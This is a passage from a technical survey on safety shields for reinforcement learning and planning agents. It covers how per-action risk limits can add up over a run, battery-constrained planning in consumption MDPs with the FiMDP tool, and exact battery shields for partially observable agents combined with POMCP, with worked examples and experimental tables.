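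| Limit on action risk | Reward | Falls into the lava |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | reasonable by the end of training | continued throughout training |
| 0.01 | high from early in training | few |
| 0.001 | high from early in training | few |

The shields made the agent keep a minimum distance from the lava, and that distance depended on the limit. The unshielded agent's results show that an agent can do its task fairly well and still keep having accidents, even when the penalty for an accident is as large as the reward for success.

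In the second grid, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by another actor. It gained 1 point for reaching the goal, and lost 1 point if caught and 0.01 points per step. The shield used a stochastic game with a risk limit of 0. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the other actor. The unshielded agent's reward stayed low, and it was still being caught at the end of training. The other actor followed a fixed patrol route, so it was far less dangerous than the opponent in the shield's game. The shield still left the agent enough room to reach the goal in this grid, but it might not in a narrower one.

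### Three states in which small risks add up

Pranger and Könighofer write that a shield computed by the sound method "provably enforces the specified safety threshold". This is true of the whole run if the limit is 0, but with a positive limit it's true only of each individual action, and only if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. A three-state chain from Heck and colleagues shows the difference.

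In each of the first two states, the agent chooses between a safe action, which takes it to the next state, and a risky one, which does the same with probability 0.9 and leads to disaster with probability 0.1. In the third state, it has no choice and reaches disaster with probability 0.1. V_min is therefore 0.1 in all three states.

The risky action in the first state has an action risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, assuming the agent then chooses the safe action in the second state. The risky action in the second state also has an action risk of 0.19, which doesn't include the risk already taken in the first. A shield with a limit of 0.19 allows both. But an agent that takes both survives with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so its total risk is 0.271.

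| Risky actions taken | Total risk |
|---|---|
| none | 0.1 |
| one, in either state | 0.19 |
| two | 0.271 |

The gap grows as the chain gets longer. If twenty states with a choice come before the last one, every risky action still has an action risk of 0.19, but taking all of them leads to disaster with probability 0.89.

No choice of δ solves this. The first two states have the same V_min and the same action risks, so the multiplicative, additive and absolute rules each allow the risky action in both states or in neither. If the threshold for the whole run is ν = 0.2, the shield should allow it once, in whichever state the agent prefers. It can only do this if it keeps a record of the agent's earlier actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents the same choice in a chain with four risky actions and a threshold of 0.1. The designer can allow a risky action whenever the agent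 could still behave safely afterwards, or only if the agent has not taken one before.

Heck and colleagues prove that this failure can occur for any δ and ν strictly between 0 and 1. For each such pair, there is an MDP in which the multiplicative shield lets an agent make a series of choices that no safe policy would make. There is also an MDP in which the shield blocks a choice even though the agent could not exceed ν whatever it did next.

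In a grid where the agent can turn back, limiting the risk of each action may not usefully limit the total risk. On the slippery grid with a limit of 0.1, the shield allows the agent to step from the start onto the first ice cell and back again. Each of these moves has an action risk of 0.1, and each round trip ends in the pit with probability 0.1. After seven round trips, the agent has more likely than not fallen in, and it is certain to fall in if it continues forever.

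Jansen and colleagues knew that a series of bad choices could lead to a high total risk. They discuss a stricter rule that assumes the agent will behave as dangerously as possible after the current action. This limits the total risk, but it may leave the agent without any allowed action. At the start of the slippery grid, for example, the rule would block every move under any risk limit below 1, because the agent could still walk into a pit later, whatever it does first.

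### How far the agent has to look ahead

A shield with a finite horizon can also miss risks beyond that horizon. Brorholt and colleagues test this with a memoryless shield that limits the risk of each action to 0.05. If no action meets this limit, the shield allows those whose risk is within 0.01 of the lowest. In one environment, the agent chooses between two roads at a crossroads and then follows its road for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other offers more reward but may lead to an accident.

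With horizons of 6 to 75 steps, the final policies had an accident in 40.1% of episodes, the same rate as without a shield. With horizons of 100 steps or more, they had none. Only the decision at the crossroads mattered, so a shield that detected the danger later could not help.

In another environment, the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that may pull it in. Lengthening the horizon from 6 to 200 steps reduced the accident rate from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also reduced the average reward from 24.6 to 1.2. A longer horizon makes the shield stricter because more can go wrong in 200 steps than in 6, while the risk limit stays the same.

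### The case for shields without memory

These shields often prevent most accidents, although they don't limit total risk. The table shows how often the final policies in Brorholt and colleagues' experiments had an accident, averaged over 100 training runs. The shields used a horizon of 100 steps and a model whose probabilities the program learned during training.

| Environment | Without a shield | With a shield |
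|---|---|---|
| avoiding another aircraft | 7.3% | 8.3% |
| walking around a predator | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| crossing a field of sinkholes | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| crossroads | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| gravity well | 99.2% | 4.0% |

The shield made the largest difference where taking risks earned the unshielded agent more reward. In the aircraft environment, the shield did not help, and the accident rate exceeded 5%. It relied mostly on its fallback there because it had too little data about the other aircraft's random movements to find actions that met the risk limit. This result therefore reflects the learning of the model as much as the limit on each action's risk.

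Memoryless shields also take little computation to use, because once the risks are in a table, each decision needs only one lookup and a comparison. The allowed actions depend only on the current state, so the program does not have to store the agent's history, and the shielded environment is an MDP with the same states as before. The conference version of Jansen and colleagues' paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020), compares these shields with permissive policies, which are sets of allowed actions designed to satisfy a probabilistic specification as a whole. Computing permissive policies takes even more work than model checking, which is already the bottleneck for large grids.

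If the length of the run is known, an additive shield can guarantee a limit on total risk. Each allowed action raises the expected value of V_min by at most δ, so after T steps the probability of having reached a bad state is at most the initial V_min plus T × δ. In the three-state chain, with δ = 0.09 and two choices, the bound is 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28, just above the true maximum of 0.271. For a run of 100 steps that starts with V_min = 0, the designer can guarantee ν = 0.1 by setting δ = 0.001. But this divides the permitted risk equally among the 100 steps, so the shield blocks a single risk of 0.05 even if the agent needs to take it and takes no other risk in the run.

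## Planning with a battery counted outside the state

The tools in the previous section list every state of a model, so adding a battery quickly makes the model too big for them. If the charge is part of the state, a 50 by 50 grid with a 400-unit battery has about a million states, because each of the 2,500 cells appears once for every charge level from 0 to 400. Each further resource multiplies the number of states again. *Careful Autonomous Agents in Environments With Multiple Common Resources* (2022) adds the levels of several resources to the state. With two 100-unit tanks, every cell would appear 101 × 101 = 10,201 times.

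A consumption MDP leaves the battery level out of the state. Blahoudek and colleagues found an algorithm for these models whose running time hardly depends on the size of the battery. For each state, it computes the least charge the agent needs to be sure of never running out, and the least it needs to also reach its goal with probability 1.

### Notation and assumptions

In what follows, C(s, a) is the number of units that action a uses in state s, and a charger is a reload state.

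*Fuel in Markov Decision Processes (FiMDP)* (Blahoudek, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) presents a software tool for these models. In the tool, the battery refills when the agent arrives at a charger, not when it leaves. This can affect safety only if the agent starts at a charger with a partly empty battery, because under both rules the agent must reach a charger on the charge it already has.

A policy is safe if none of its possible runs needs more charge than the battery holds. The algorithm also assumes that every loop the agent can take uses some charge. This is realistic, since most machines use some power even when idle, and it means a safe agent must keep returning to chargers.

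### The least charge that keeps a robot safe

Suppose a robot is at a charger K. The only road out uses 1 unit of charge and leads at random to place A or place B. Reaching the goal from A takes 1 more unit, and returning to K from B takes 3. The run ends at the goal, so the robot needs no charge there. To leave K safely, its battery must hold 1 + max(1, 3) = 4 units. This requirement does not depend on the probabilities of A and B, so the robot needs 4 units even if it ends up at B only once in a million trips.

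In general, the charge the robot needs in a state s is

need(s) = min over actions a of [ C(s, a) + max over possible next states s′ of need(s′) ]

where a next state that is a charger, or the goal, counts as 0. The robot picks the action, so the formula takes the minimum over actions. It can't pick the outcome, so the formula takes the maximum over next states. For a charger, need(s) is the charge that takes the robot from there to the next charger or the goal in the worst case.

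A charger is only useful if the robot can get away from it again. Let's add a second charger, L, which is 2 units from B. The only road from L leads to K and costs 6 units. A robot with a capacity of 4 can refill at L, but will then run out on the way to K. The algorithm finds such traps as follows:

1. Count every charger as usable.
2. Set need(s) to infinity for every state, then apply the formula repeatedly until nothing changes.
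3. If a usable charger needs more than the capacity, stop counting it as a charger.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every remaining charger passes.

The remaining chargers have a safety level of 0, since the robot may arrive there with an empty battery. The safety level of any other state is need(s), or infinity if need(s) exceeds the capacity. The pseudocode by Blahoudek and colleagues returns need(s) for chargers too, but their level update and their rule for safe actions require 0 there.

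The table shows need(s) for each place, depending on which chargers still count.

| Place | K and L count | Only K counts | Neither counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | infinite |
| K | 3 | 4 | infinite |
| L | 6 | 6 | infinite |

With a capacity of 4, the algorithm drops L after the first round because L requires 6 units. Without L, the robot needs 3 units at B and 4 at K. K still passes because its requirement equals the capacity, and the algorithm stops. With a capacity of 3, K passes the first round but fails the second, and only A and the goal are safe. With a capacity of 6, both chargers pass, and the robot needs only 2 units at B. A bigger battery can therefore lower the charge the robot needs at a particular place, because it makes more chargers usable.

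If a move can fail any number of times between chargers, as it can for the rover in the first section, the energy needed stays infinite whatever the battery's capacity.

### The least charge that gets it to the goal

A safe robot may never reach its goal. For instance, it could drive back and forth forever between a charger and the next junction. Blahoudek and colleagues therefore run a second calculation, which an adapted version of their example can illustrate.

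A robot has a battery capacity of 20 units, and its charger is 1 unit from a junction. At the junction, the robot can use 2 units to return to the charger or 5 units to attempt to reach the goal. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.5. If it fails, the robot is 5 units from the charger.

The second calculation first looks for the charge that gives the robot any chance at all of reaching the goal without risking an empty battery. At least one outcome of the action must leave enough charge to continue towards the goal. After the other outcomes, the robot only has to survive. The charge needed for action a is therefore

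C(s, a) + min over possible next states s′ of max( goal(s′), safe(t) for every other possible next state t )

where goal(s′) is the goal level calculated so far and safe(t) is the safety level from the first calculation. The goal levels start at 0 for the goal and infinity elsewhere. In the example, they then develop like this:

1. At the junction, an attempt needs 5 + max(0, 5) = 10 units. The algorithm notes "attempt from 10 units".
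2. At the charger, the robot needs 1 + 10 = 11 units to get to the junction and make an attempt. This is within the capacity of 20, so the charger's goal level becomes 0.
3. At the junction, returning to the charger needs only 2 + 0 = 2 units. The algorithm notes "return from 2 units".

Together, the notes define a policy for the junction, where the robot returns to the charger when it has 2 to 9 units and tries to reach the goal when it has 10 or more. It arrives from the charger with 19 units, so it tries every time. The chance that it fails n times in a row is 0.5 to the power n, so it reaches the goal with probability 1.

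With a capacity of 10, the charger would still be safe, because the trip to the junction and back takes only 3 units. But the robot would arrive at the junction with 9 units, one too few for an attempt. The algorithm therefore drops any charger whose goal level exceeds the capacity, and repeats both calculations with the remaining chargers.

This also keeps the robot out of places that are safe but have no exit. Suppose a shortcut from the charger leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a closed yard that has its own charger. The robot could survive in the yard forever, so the shortcut passes the first calculation. The second calculation removes the yard's charger because the goal can't be reached from the yard. In the next round, without that charger, a robot in the yard would eventually run out of charge, so the shortcut is no longer safe and the robot takes the road to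 the junction instead.

Once every remaining charger passes, each visit to a charger gives the robot at least some fixed chance of reaching the goal. It keeps returning to chargers until it succeeds, so it succeeds with probability 1. Blahoudek and colleagues prove this for a more demanding task, in which the agent has to keep visiting a set of targets, as on a patrol.

The safety levels would be the same if an opponent chose the outcomes, but the result about reaching the goal requires the outcomes to be random. An opponent could make every attempt at the junction fail, and then no policy would guarantee that the robot ever reaches the goal.

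### Why a bigger battery adds so little work

A capacity of one million takes 20 bits to write in binary, and doubling the capacity adds one bit. If the battery level is part of the state, doubling the capacity also doubles the number of states. The algorithm for consumption MDPs keeps the level outside the state, so it only has to add and compare slightly longer numbers.

The number of passes through the states does not depend on the capacity either. A loop on the way to a charger only uses up charge, so the best route never visits a state twice. Step 2 of the safety calculation therefore needs at most as many passes as there are states. Each round except the last drops at least one charger, so there is at most one more round than there are chargers.

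The goal calculation may need longer routes, because going to a charger first can make sense. But a robot gains nothing from refilling twice at the same charger on its way to the goal, or from looping between two refills. So with |S| states and |R| chargers, |R| + (|R| + 1) · (|S| − |R| + 1) passes are enough. For 100 states and 5 chargers, this is 581 passes per round, regardless of battery capacity.

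The policy also stays small. The robot's choice depends on its battery level, but the program stores one action per interval of levels rather than one per level. Each state needs only a few intervals, such as 2 to 9 and 10 to 20 at the junction.

### From levels to a shield

Blahoudek and colleagues compute one policy, but a shield should leave the agent as much choice as possible. *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2023) derives a shield from the same levels for agents that cannot see their state. In the simpler case where the agent can see its state, the shield allows an action if, after every possible outcome, the battery still holds at least the level needed to reach the goal with probability 1.

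At the junction, this shield allows the agent to return to the charger if it has at least 2 units and to make an attempt if it has at least 10, so an agent with 15 units may do either. The shield only has to store one number for each state and action. It blocks an action only if that action could empty the battery or leave the agent with no way to be certain of reaching the goal. However, the shield doesn't ensure that the agent reaches the goal, because an agent that always returns to the charger also obeys it.

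### Tests in Manhattan, on Mars and under water

Blahoudek and colleagues first tested the algorithm on an electric car in Manhattan, between 42nd and 116th Street. The states include the street intersections, and the intersections near real fast-charging stations are chargers. The car always reaches the intersection it chose, but the charge it uses depends on the traffic. Since each action in a consumption MDP uses a fixed amount of charge, the car first moves at random to one of three intermediate states, which differ in how much charge the car needs to complete the trip. The car had to keep visiting targets from a random set of 100.

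The model has 7,378 states without the battery level. Including the level in the state, with a capacity of 95, raises this to 527,475, about 71 times as many. The new algorithm's running time levelled off once the capacity exceeded 95, presumably because a bigger battery no longer changed which routes were possible, while the time for the model with levels in the state kept growing. The comparison favoured this second model because its measured time covered only one step of the calculation, which finds the regions where a car can stay forever.

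They also modelled a rover and a helicopter on Mars to find the algorithm's limits. The rover has unlimited energy, and its moves have random outcomes. The helicopter's moves always succeed, but it has to recharge at the rover. On a grid of n by n cells, each vehicle can be in n² places, so the model has n⁴ states. The algorithm took at most seven minutes for 160,000 states, a grid of only 20 by 20, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of states. Leaving the battery level out of the state removes one cause of growth, but with several vehicles the number of states still rises steeply with the size of the grid.

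The 2021 tool paper by Blahoudek and colleagues adds grids in which an underwater vehicle moves through random ocean currents. In each of eight directions, the vehicle can make a weak move, which uses little energy but may let it drift off course, or a strong move, which uses much more energy but always succeeds. With strong moves, the vehicle can always reach a charger using a known amount of energy, if one is close enough.

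The experiments compared FiMDP with the model checker Storm on the same grids, with the battery level included in Storm's states. For grids with sides of 10, 20 and 50 cells, and larger battery capacities on the larger grids, the slowest calculations took roughly 0.04, 0.6 and 15 seconds respectively. Storm was faster on small problems because it is written in C++ and FiMDP in Python, which is slower. FiMDP was faster on all others, and its running time did not grow with the capacity. These results come from a single type of grid, but they fit the theory, which predicts that FiMDP's advantage grows with the capacity.

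### When "with probability 1" takes too long

The algorithm considers only whether an outcome is possible, not how likely it is, so its policies can take extremely long to reach the goal. The tool paper gives an example with two actions. The first needs one unit of charge but leads towards the goal only with probability 0.1, and otherwise takes the agent to a charger. The second has a guaranteed outcome but needs two units. The basic algorithm favours the first because it looks for the lowest possible charge level.

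FiMDP therefore includes two modified versions that account for the probabilities. In the example, one uses the unreliable action only when the agent has one unit left. A test in the underwater grid, with one charger and one target, compared them over 10,000 simulated runs of up to 10,000 steps each.

| Version of the algorithm | Average number of steps to the target |
|---|---|
| basic | never arrived |
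| goal-leaning | 124 |
| goal-leaning with a threshold of 0.1 | 62 |

All three policies are safe and reach the target with probability 1 if the run has no time limit. That guarantee is of little use to a vehicle with a job to do without some control over the expected time to reach the target.

FiMDP can also calculate how large a battery has to be. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Multi-Agent Minimal-Capacity Planning* (2021) describes the method, which divides targets among several identical agents so that each needs as little capacity as possible. In a test with three underwater vehicles and seven targets, a capacity of 15 was enough if one vehicle stayed idle, but the required capacity rose to 54 if every vehicle had to visit at least one target. Using all three may be faster, so a designer has to weigh any time saved against the cost of larger batteries.

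### Why a limit on average use is not enough

Constrained MDPs are a common way to include costs in planning. They limit an expected value, for example "the agent uses at most 3 units on average". Ajdarów and colleagues point out that such a limit does not stop the battery from running out between two charges.

Neither type of model can replace the other. If the robot at charger K gets to A with probability 0.9 and to B with probability 0.1, a trip to the goal or back to the charger uses 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.2 units on average. This is within a limit of 3 units, but a robot with a capacity of 3 would get stranded on one trip in ten. Conversely, a robot that patrols forever and recharges in time never runs out, although its total use eventually exceeds any limit.

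### Solar panels and other gradual chargers

Unlike consumption MDPs, energy models allow partial recharges. Each action adds a positive or negative number of units to the battery level, so a robot can charge gradually from a solar panel. *Careful Autonomous Agents in Environments With Multiple Common Resources* also uses gradual charging, and any charge beyond the capacity is lost.

This flexibility makes planning harder. Suppose a solar panel supplies 1 unit per step and the next trip takes 1,000 units. The robot must stay in the sun for 1,000 steps, so it has to return to the same state many times, and the limit on the number of passes no longer holds. Blahoudek and colleagues note that even deciding whether an agent can keep its energy from dropping below zero against an opponent is at least as hard as solving mean-payoff games. In these games, two players move along a graph and compete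 over the long-run average of the numbers on its edges. Whether an algorithm can solve them in polynomial time is a well-known open problem, and the same difficulty applies to energy models with random outcomes.

A designer can sometimes avoid the problem of gradual charging by treating a long stop in the sun as a single full charge. But the guarantee fails if the robot has to leave with a half-full battery. Adding the battery level to the state handles gradual charging correctly but makes the model larger.

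Other extensions keep the full recharge but change the task. *Resource-Constrained Robotic Planning in the face of Mixed Uncertainty* (2026) combines random outcomes with outcomes that an opponent chooses, for cases where the designer knows only some of the probabilities. The battery must last whatever the opponent does, but the robot no longer has to complete its task with probability 1. The planner looks for the policy with the highest probability of success, so it can also be used for tasks that no policy can guarantee to complete.

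## A battery shield for an agent with a noisy position sensor

The algorithm in the previous section compares the battery with the charge needed in the robot's current state, so the robot has to know where it is. A robot with a noisy position sensor can only narrow its position to a set of possible cells. Ajdarów and colleagues compute a shield for such robots and combine it with a planner that looks for an efficient route to the goal.

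### The task and its assumptions

The agent must reach a goal state with probability 1 and never exhaust its battery. A policy that meets both requirements is a safe goal policy, and the task is to find the one with the lowest expected cost. This cost may measure time, for example, and is separate from the battery charge that actions use.

The model is a consumption POMDP, in which the agent can't see its state but can read its battery level. If the battery meter may be off by up to ε, the designer subtracts ε from the reading to be safe. The agent also recognises chargers and the goal when it reaches them. As before, every loop on the way to the goal uses some charge.

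The battery meter can also help the agent work out where it is. If a move uses 1 unit from one possible cell and 2 units from another, the drop in charge shows which cell the agent was in. Ajdarów and colleagues therefore update the belief support using both the observation and the battery level. They also rewrite the model so that each action uses the same charge in all states that look alike. They do this by splitting each action into two steps and letting the agent observe, between the steps, the amount used.

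### One number for each belief support and action

A trap is a combination of a belief support and a battery level from which no safe goal policy exists. Ajdarów and colleagues call a shield exact if it has three properties:

- every policy that obeys the shield is safe;
- no policy that obeys it ever enters a trap;
- every safe goal policy obeys it.

Together, these properties determine what the shield must block and what it must allow, so there is only one exact shield for each model. (It may do anything once the battery has already run out.)

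For each belief support and action, this shield needs to store only the lowest battery level at which it allows the action. It can ignore the rest of the agent's history because "never" and "with probability 1" depend only on which outcomes are possible. A single number is enough because a policy that works at a given battery level also works at any higher level.

For example, suppose a corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4 from west to east, with a charger at each end. Every move succeeds and uses one unit of battery, and the robot can reach its goal from either charger. The position sensor reads "2", and the robot has worked out that it is in cell 1 or cell 3.

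| What the robot knows | Charge needed to go west | Charge needed to go east |
|---|---|---|
| it is in cell 1 | 1 | 3 |
| it is in cell 3 | 3 | 1 |
| it is in cell 1 or cell 3 | 3 | 3 |

A robot needs one unit if it knows its cell, because it can head for the nearer charger, but three if it doesn't, because either direction may be the wrong one. Computing the level for each cell with the fully observable algorithm and taking the larger one gives only one unit, which could leave the robot stranded in the middle.

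### Adding a guess to the belief support

To find the right numbers, Ajdarów and colleagues turn the POMDP into a consumption MDP, which they can solve with the existing algorithm. If the states of this MDP are simply belief supports, a goal can look reachable when it isn't. One of their examples, retold here with a robot, shows this.

The robot's first move takes it at random to junction P or Q, which look the same. At P, east leads to charger R and west to charger T. At Q, the directions are swapped. The chargers also look the same. At R, each step may take the robot to the goal or leave it at R. T has no exit. Every step uses one unit of battery charge.

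No safe goal policy exists here, because the robot can't tell which way to turn and may stay at T forever. But in a model whose states are belief supports, the goal is always reachable from the support {R, T}, because it is reachable from R. An algorithm that assumes a fixed chance of reaching the goal on every attempt would wrongly predict that the robot eventually succeeds.

The solution is to add a guess, which the paper calls a token, to each support. Each state of the new model pairs a belief support with one of its members, the guessed true state. After each action, the guess moves to a possible successor state that fits the new observation. If there is no such state, the robot loses the guess for good. The model can now distinguish {R, T} with guess R from {R, T} with guess T. The goal is reachable from the first but not the second.

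The fully observable algorithm still gives the wrong answer when applied directly to this model, because it lets the robot's choice depend on the guess. It sends the robot east if the guess is P and west if the guess is Q. In the model, the robot then always reaches R, as if its guesses were always right, but the real robot doesn't have this information.

### The pruning loop

Ajdarów and colleagues correct this error by removing chargers, much as the algorithm in the previous section does:

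1. For each support and guess, compute the least charge with which the robot can stay safe and have some chance of reaching the goal from the guessed state.
2. If this charge is infinite for any guess in a support made up of chargers, stop counting that support as a charger, whatever the guess.
3. Repeat both steps until nothing changes.

In the example, the loop produces these levels:

| Support and guess | First round | After pruning {R, T} |
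|---|---|---|
| start | 2 | infinite |
| {P, Q}, guess P | 1 | infinite |
| {P, Q}, guess Q | 1 | infinite |
| {R, T}, guess R | 0 | infinite |
| {R, T}, guess T | infinite | infinite |

In the first round, the algorithm wrongly calculates that two units are enough at the start. But the goal can't be reached from guess T, so the algorithm stops counting {R, T} as a charger. The robot might then stay there until its battery runs out, so every level becomes infinite. The shield therefore allows no action at the start, which indicates that the task is impossible. If T had a road to R, the algorithm would remove no chargers and two units would be enough.

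When the loop ends, the robot has a chance of reaching the goal from every state in each remaining charger support. The proof uses this to construct a policy that reaches the goal with probability 1. At a charger, the robot guesses at random which state in the support it is in and follows a plan suited to that state for a fixed number of steps. If the guess is right, the robot may reach the goal. A wrong guess delays the robot but doesn't endanger it, because the plan is safe for every state in the support. If the robot hasn't reached the goal after those steps, it goes safely to the next charger and guesses again.

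The program can now fill in the shield's table. For each action, it adds the energy the action uses to the battery level needed afterwards, for every state in the support and every support that may result. It records the largest sum in the table. If that sum exceeds the battery's capacity, it records infinity instead, and the shield always blocks the action.

### Exponential in theory, feasible with a good sensor

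A model with n states has 2^n sets of states, and the algorithm may have to consider all of them. Ajdarów and colleagues state a running time of 2^n times a polynomial in the size of the model, but the proof in their appendix gives a bound with a second factor of 2^n. Both bounds are exponential in the number of states. As before, the battery's capacity affects the running time much less.

In practice, far fewer supports may occur. In the underwater grids, the sensor reports a cell in the immediate neighbourhood of the vehicle's true cell, so each reading is consistent with at most five cells, which have 31 non-empty subsets. A 20-by-20 grid has 400 possible readings, so at most 400 × 31 = 12,400 supports are possible once the vehicle has taken a reading, compared with about 10^120 sets of cells overall.

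This depends on the sensor's error being bounded. If every reading were possible in every cell, as with the bell-shaped error that engineers often assume, no reading would rule out a cell. The support could then only grow as the vehicle drifted, and the shield would have to plan for more and more cells until it might have no actions left to allow. The designer could ignore very large errors, but the guarantee would fail whenever one occurred.

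According to *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), the designer of this kind of shield only needs to know which transitions are possible. For a battery shield, the designer also needs to know which readings the sensor can give in each cell and how much charge each action uses.

### The shield inside a tree search

The shield keeps the goal reachable, and a planner has to find a low-cost way to reach it. Ajdarów and colleagues use POMCP, a planner for POMDPs that David Silver and Joel Veness introduced in 2010. Before each real action, POMCP simulates many possible futures and records them in a tree whose nodes are histories of actions and observations. Inside the tree, it favors actions that have had low costs so far but also tries ones it has rarely chosen. When a simulation leaves the tree, a simple rule, often a random choice,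 picks the remaining actions in what is called a rollout. POMCP then updates its cost estimates. After the simulations, it takes the action with the lowest estimate.

The combined program, *FiPOMDP*, chooses only from actions that the shield allows, whether in the tree, in the rollouts, or when it picks the real action. Shielding only the real action would also keep the battery from running out, but the cost estimates would be misleading. A route's estimated cost might be too low because the simulated robot drives past a charger where the real one will have to stop.

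POMCP represents the agent's belief with a sample of possible states, which may miss unlikely ones. *FiPOMDP* therefore also stores the exact belief support and battery level at each node for the shield to use. The sample affects only the cost estimates, so a poor sample can lengthen the route but can't make it unsafe. Other shields for POMCP, such as those in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) and *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024), can work from simulated states during the search.

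As the number of simulations grows, the probability that the program picks an optimal action approaches 1. This result applies when only the costs of a fixed number of steps count. It also gives little information about the quality of a decision based on the 100 or 1,000 simulations in the experiments.

The documentation of *FiPOMDP* states that the agent eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. As in the fully observable case, the shield alone doesn't ensure this. An agent that chose at random among the allowed actions would eventually reach the goal, because some sequence of allowed actions leads there from every situation outside a trap. A planner that always takes the action with the lowest estimate might never reach it if its estimates are poor.

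### Tigers, underwater vehicles and Manhattan

Ajdarów and colleagues tested the program on three kinds of problem. The smallest, adapted from *Stochastic Shortest Path with Energy Constraints in POMDPs* (2016), is a version of Tiger, a classic POMDP puzzle. An agent stands in front of two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger. It can listen before it chooses, but it sometimes mishears. Each listen uses one unit from a battery of ten, and each time the agent recharges, the tiger and the treasure swap places with probability 0.2, so the agent can't collect evidence indefinitely. If it hears correctly with probability 0.85, ten listens point to the right door about 99% of the time. In the "fuzzy" version, where this probability is 0.6, the figure is about 73%.

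The underwater grids add a noisy position sensor to the grids in the previous section. The battery holds 12 to 20 units, depending on the grid. A strong move uses two units and a weak one uses one. Each step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 1,000, and a run lasts at most 100 steps.

The largest problem is the electric car in Manhattan from the previous section. Here the car knows its position but not whether traffic is low, medium or peak, which affects how much charge it will use.

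The table compares POMCP with and without the shield over 1,000 runs for each version of Tiger and 100 runs for each of the other problems. "Survived" means the battery never ran out.

| Problem | States | Survived, with and without shield | Reached the goal, with and without shield | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, simple | 8 | 100% and 99.9% | 99.5% and 99.4% | under 1 s |
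| Tiger, fuzzy | 8 | 100% and 86.8% | 57.3% and 48.5% | under 1 s |
| Underwater, 8 × 8 | 64 | 100% and 61% | 98% and 60% | 10.65 s |
| Underwater, 12 × 12 | 144 | 100% and 8% | 92% and 7% | 76.99 s |
| Underwater, 16 × 16 | 256 | 100% and 4% | 87% and 3% | 215.18 s |
| Underwater, 20 × 20 | 400 | 100% and 6% | 87% and 5% | 493.87 s |
| Manhattan | 22,434 | 100% and 99% | 50% and 56% | 65 s |

The shielded agent never ran out of charge in 100 runs, as the proof guarantees. The runs alone would be weaker evidence than the proof, since they are still compatible with a failure risk of about 3% per run.

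In each underwater grid, the share of unshielded runs that survived is one percentage point higher than the share that reached the goal, so almost every unshielded vehicle that failed to reach the goal ran out of charge. With the shield, the vehicles that failed to arrive were still running after 100 steps. Ajdarów and colleagues suspect that the planner missed the goal because the costs along the way give little indication of where it is. They partly compensated for this with rollouts that tend to keep going in the same direction. They also tuned by hand how strongly the search favours actions it has rarely tried.

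In Manhattan, the unshielded car reached the goal in 56% of 100 runs, and the shielded car in 50% of 100 runs. Ajdarów and colleagues attribute the difference to a fast route with a small risk of running out of charge, which the unshielded car takes and the shielded car has to avoid. This is plausible, but the data are limited. The unshielded car ran out of charge only once, and with so few runs, the difference in success rates could easily be due to chance.

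### How the computing time grows

The largest underwater grid had 6.25 times as many states as the smallest, and its shield took 46 times as long to compute. Computation time therefore grew slightly faster than the square of the number of states, which would have given a factor of about 39. If this trend continued, the shield for a 50-by-50 grid would take more than five hours to compute. The slowest calculation on a grid of that size took about 15 seconds for a vehicle that knows its position.

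The number of states is a poor predictor of how long a shield takes to compute across different problems. Manhattan has 56 times as many states as the largest underwater grid, but its shield took about an eighth of the time. A likely reason is that each observation in Manhattan is consistent with only three states, one for each level of traffic, so the supports are small.

Planning is also slow. On the largest grid, each decision took 34 seconds with the shield and 29 without it, so a full run of 100 steps with the shield takes almost an hour. Most of that time is spent on POMCP itself, which is implemented in Python. On the smallest grid, the shield added proportionally more time, increasing each decision from 1.9 seconds to 3.2.

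### A weak opponent for the shield

These results probably exaggerate the benefit of the shield, because plain POMCP does not account for the battery level. Ajdarów and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by adding a "breakdown" state. The unshielded agent enters this state when its battery runs out and can't reach the goal from there, so running out of charge is penalized as much as failing to reach the goal for any other reason.

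This scoring gives the planner little reason to recharge on a large grid. An underwater vehicle that wanders for 100 steps loses 100 points, and so does one that runs out of charge on the way. If none of the simulations reach the goal, both outcomes score the same. Protecting the battery improves the score only once the planner has found a route to the goal that needs a recharge.

A stronger baseline would track the battery and receive a large penalty for running out. Ajdarów and colleagues announced such a comparison in a preprint but published the paper without it. A penalty would probably have raised the 6% survival rate on the largest grid, though it is unclear by how much. It would not guarantee that the battery never runs out. The experiments therefore show that the shield works and that its computing time is manageable on these problems, but they do not show how much it improves on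 a planner that takes the battery into account.

### Later work on parts of the problem

In *Taming Infinity one Chunk at a Time*, Ajdarów, Main and colleagues (2025) study models in which each step can raise or lower a counter by one. The counter can represent a battery that charges gradually, and a run ends when the counter reaches zero. They consider policies that divide the possible levels into intervals and follow one rule in each, like the robot's policy at the junction in the previous section. An algorithm can check whether such a policy reaches its target with at least a given probability. It can also search for a suitable policy if the designer fixes the intervals or limits their number and length. All these problems can be solved using memory polynomial in the input size, though possibly in a very long time. The approach allows gradual charging and a positive risk, which the exact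 shield does not, but it assumes that the agent can see its state.

*Resource-Constrained Robotic Planning in the face of Mixed Uncertainty* also assumes a visible state. Its example is a warehouse vehicle that a human operator may redirect without warning. The planner shrinks the model by removing parts of it, then adds the battery level to the remaining states, so it only partly avoids the growth in states.

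*Distinguish or Homogenize* (Guo and Wang, 2026) keeps the hidden state but removes the chargers. It describes a rescue robot in a mine with 14% of its battery left, which doesn't know whether it has detected methane or smoke from a fire. The robot can use 6% to analyse the gas, or 6% to open ventilation doors so that the same exit route works in either case, but it can't spare the charge for both.

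If each action's outcome and energy use are known for every possible fault, the least charge that guarantees success follows a rule similar to the one for battery levels. The robot can either carry out a plan that works for every remaining fault, or take another action and prepare for its worst outcome. The least charge is the smaller of the amounts needed for these options. The robot can't recharge, so no pruning loop is necessary.

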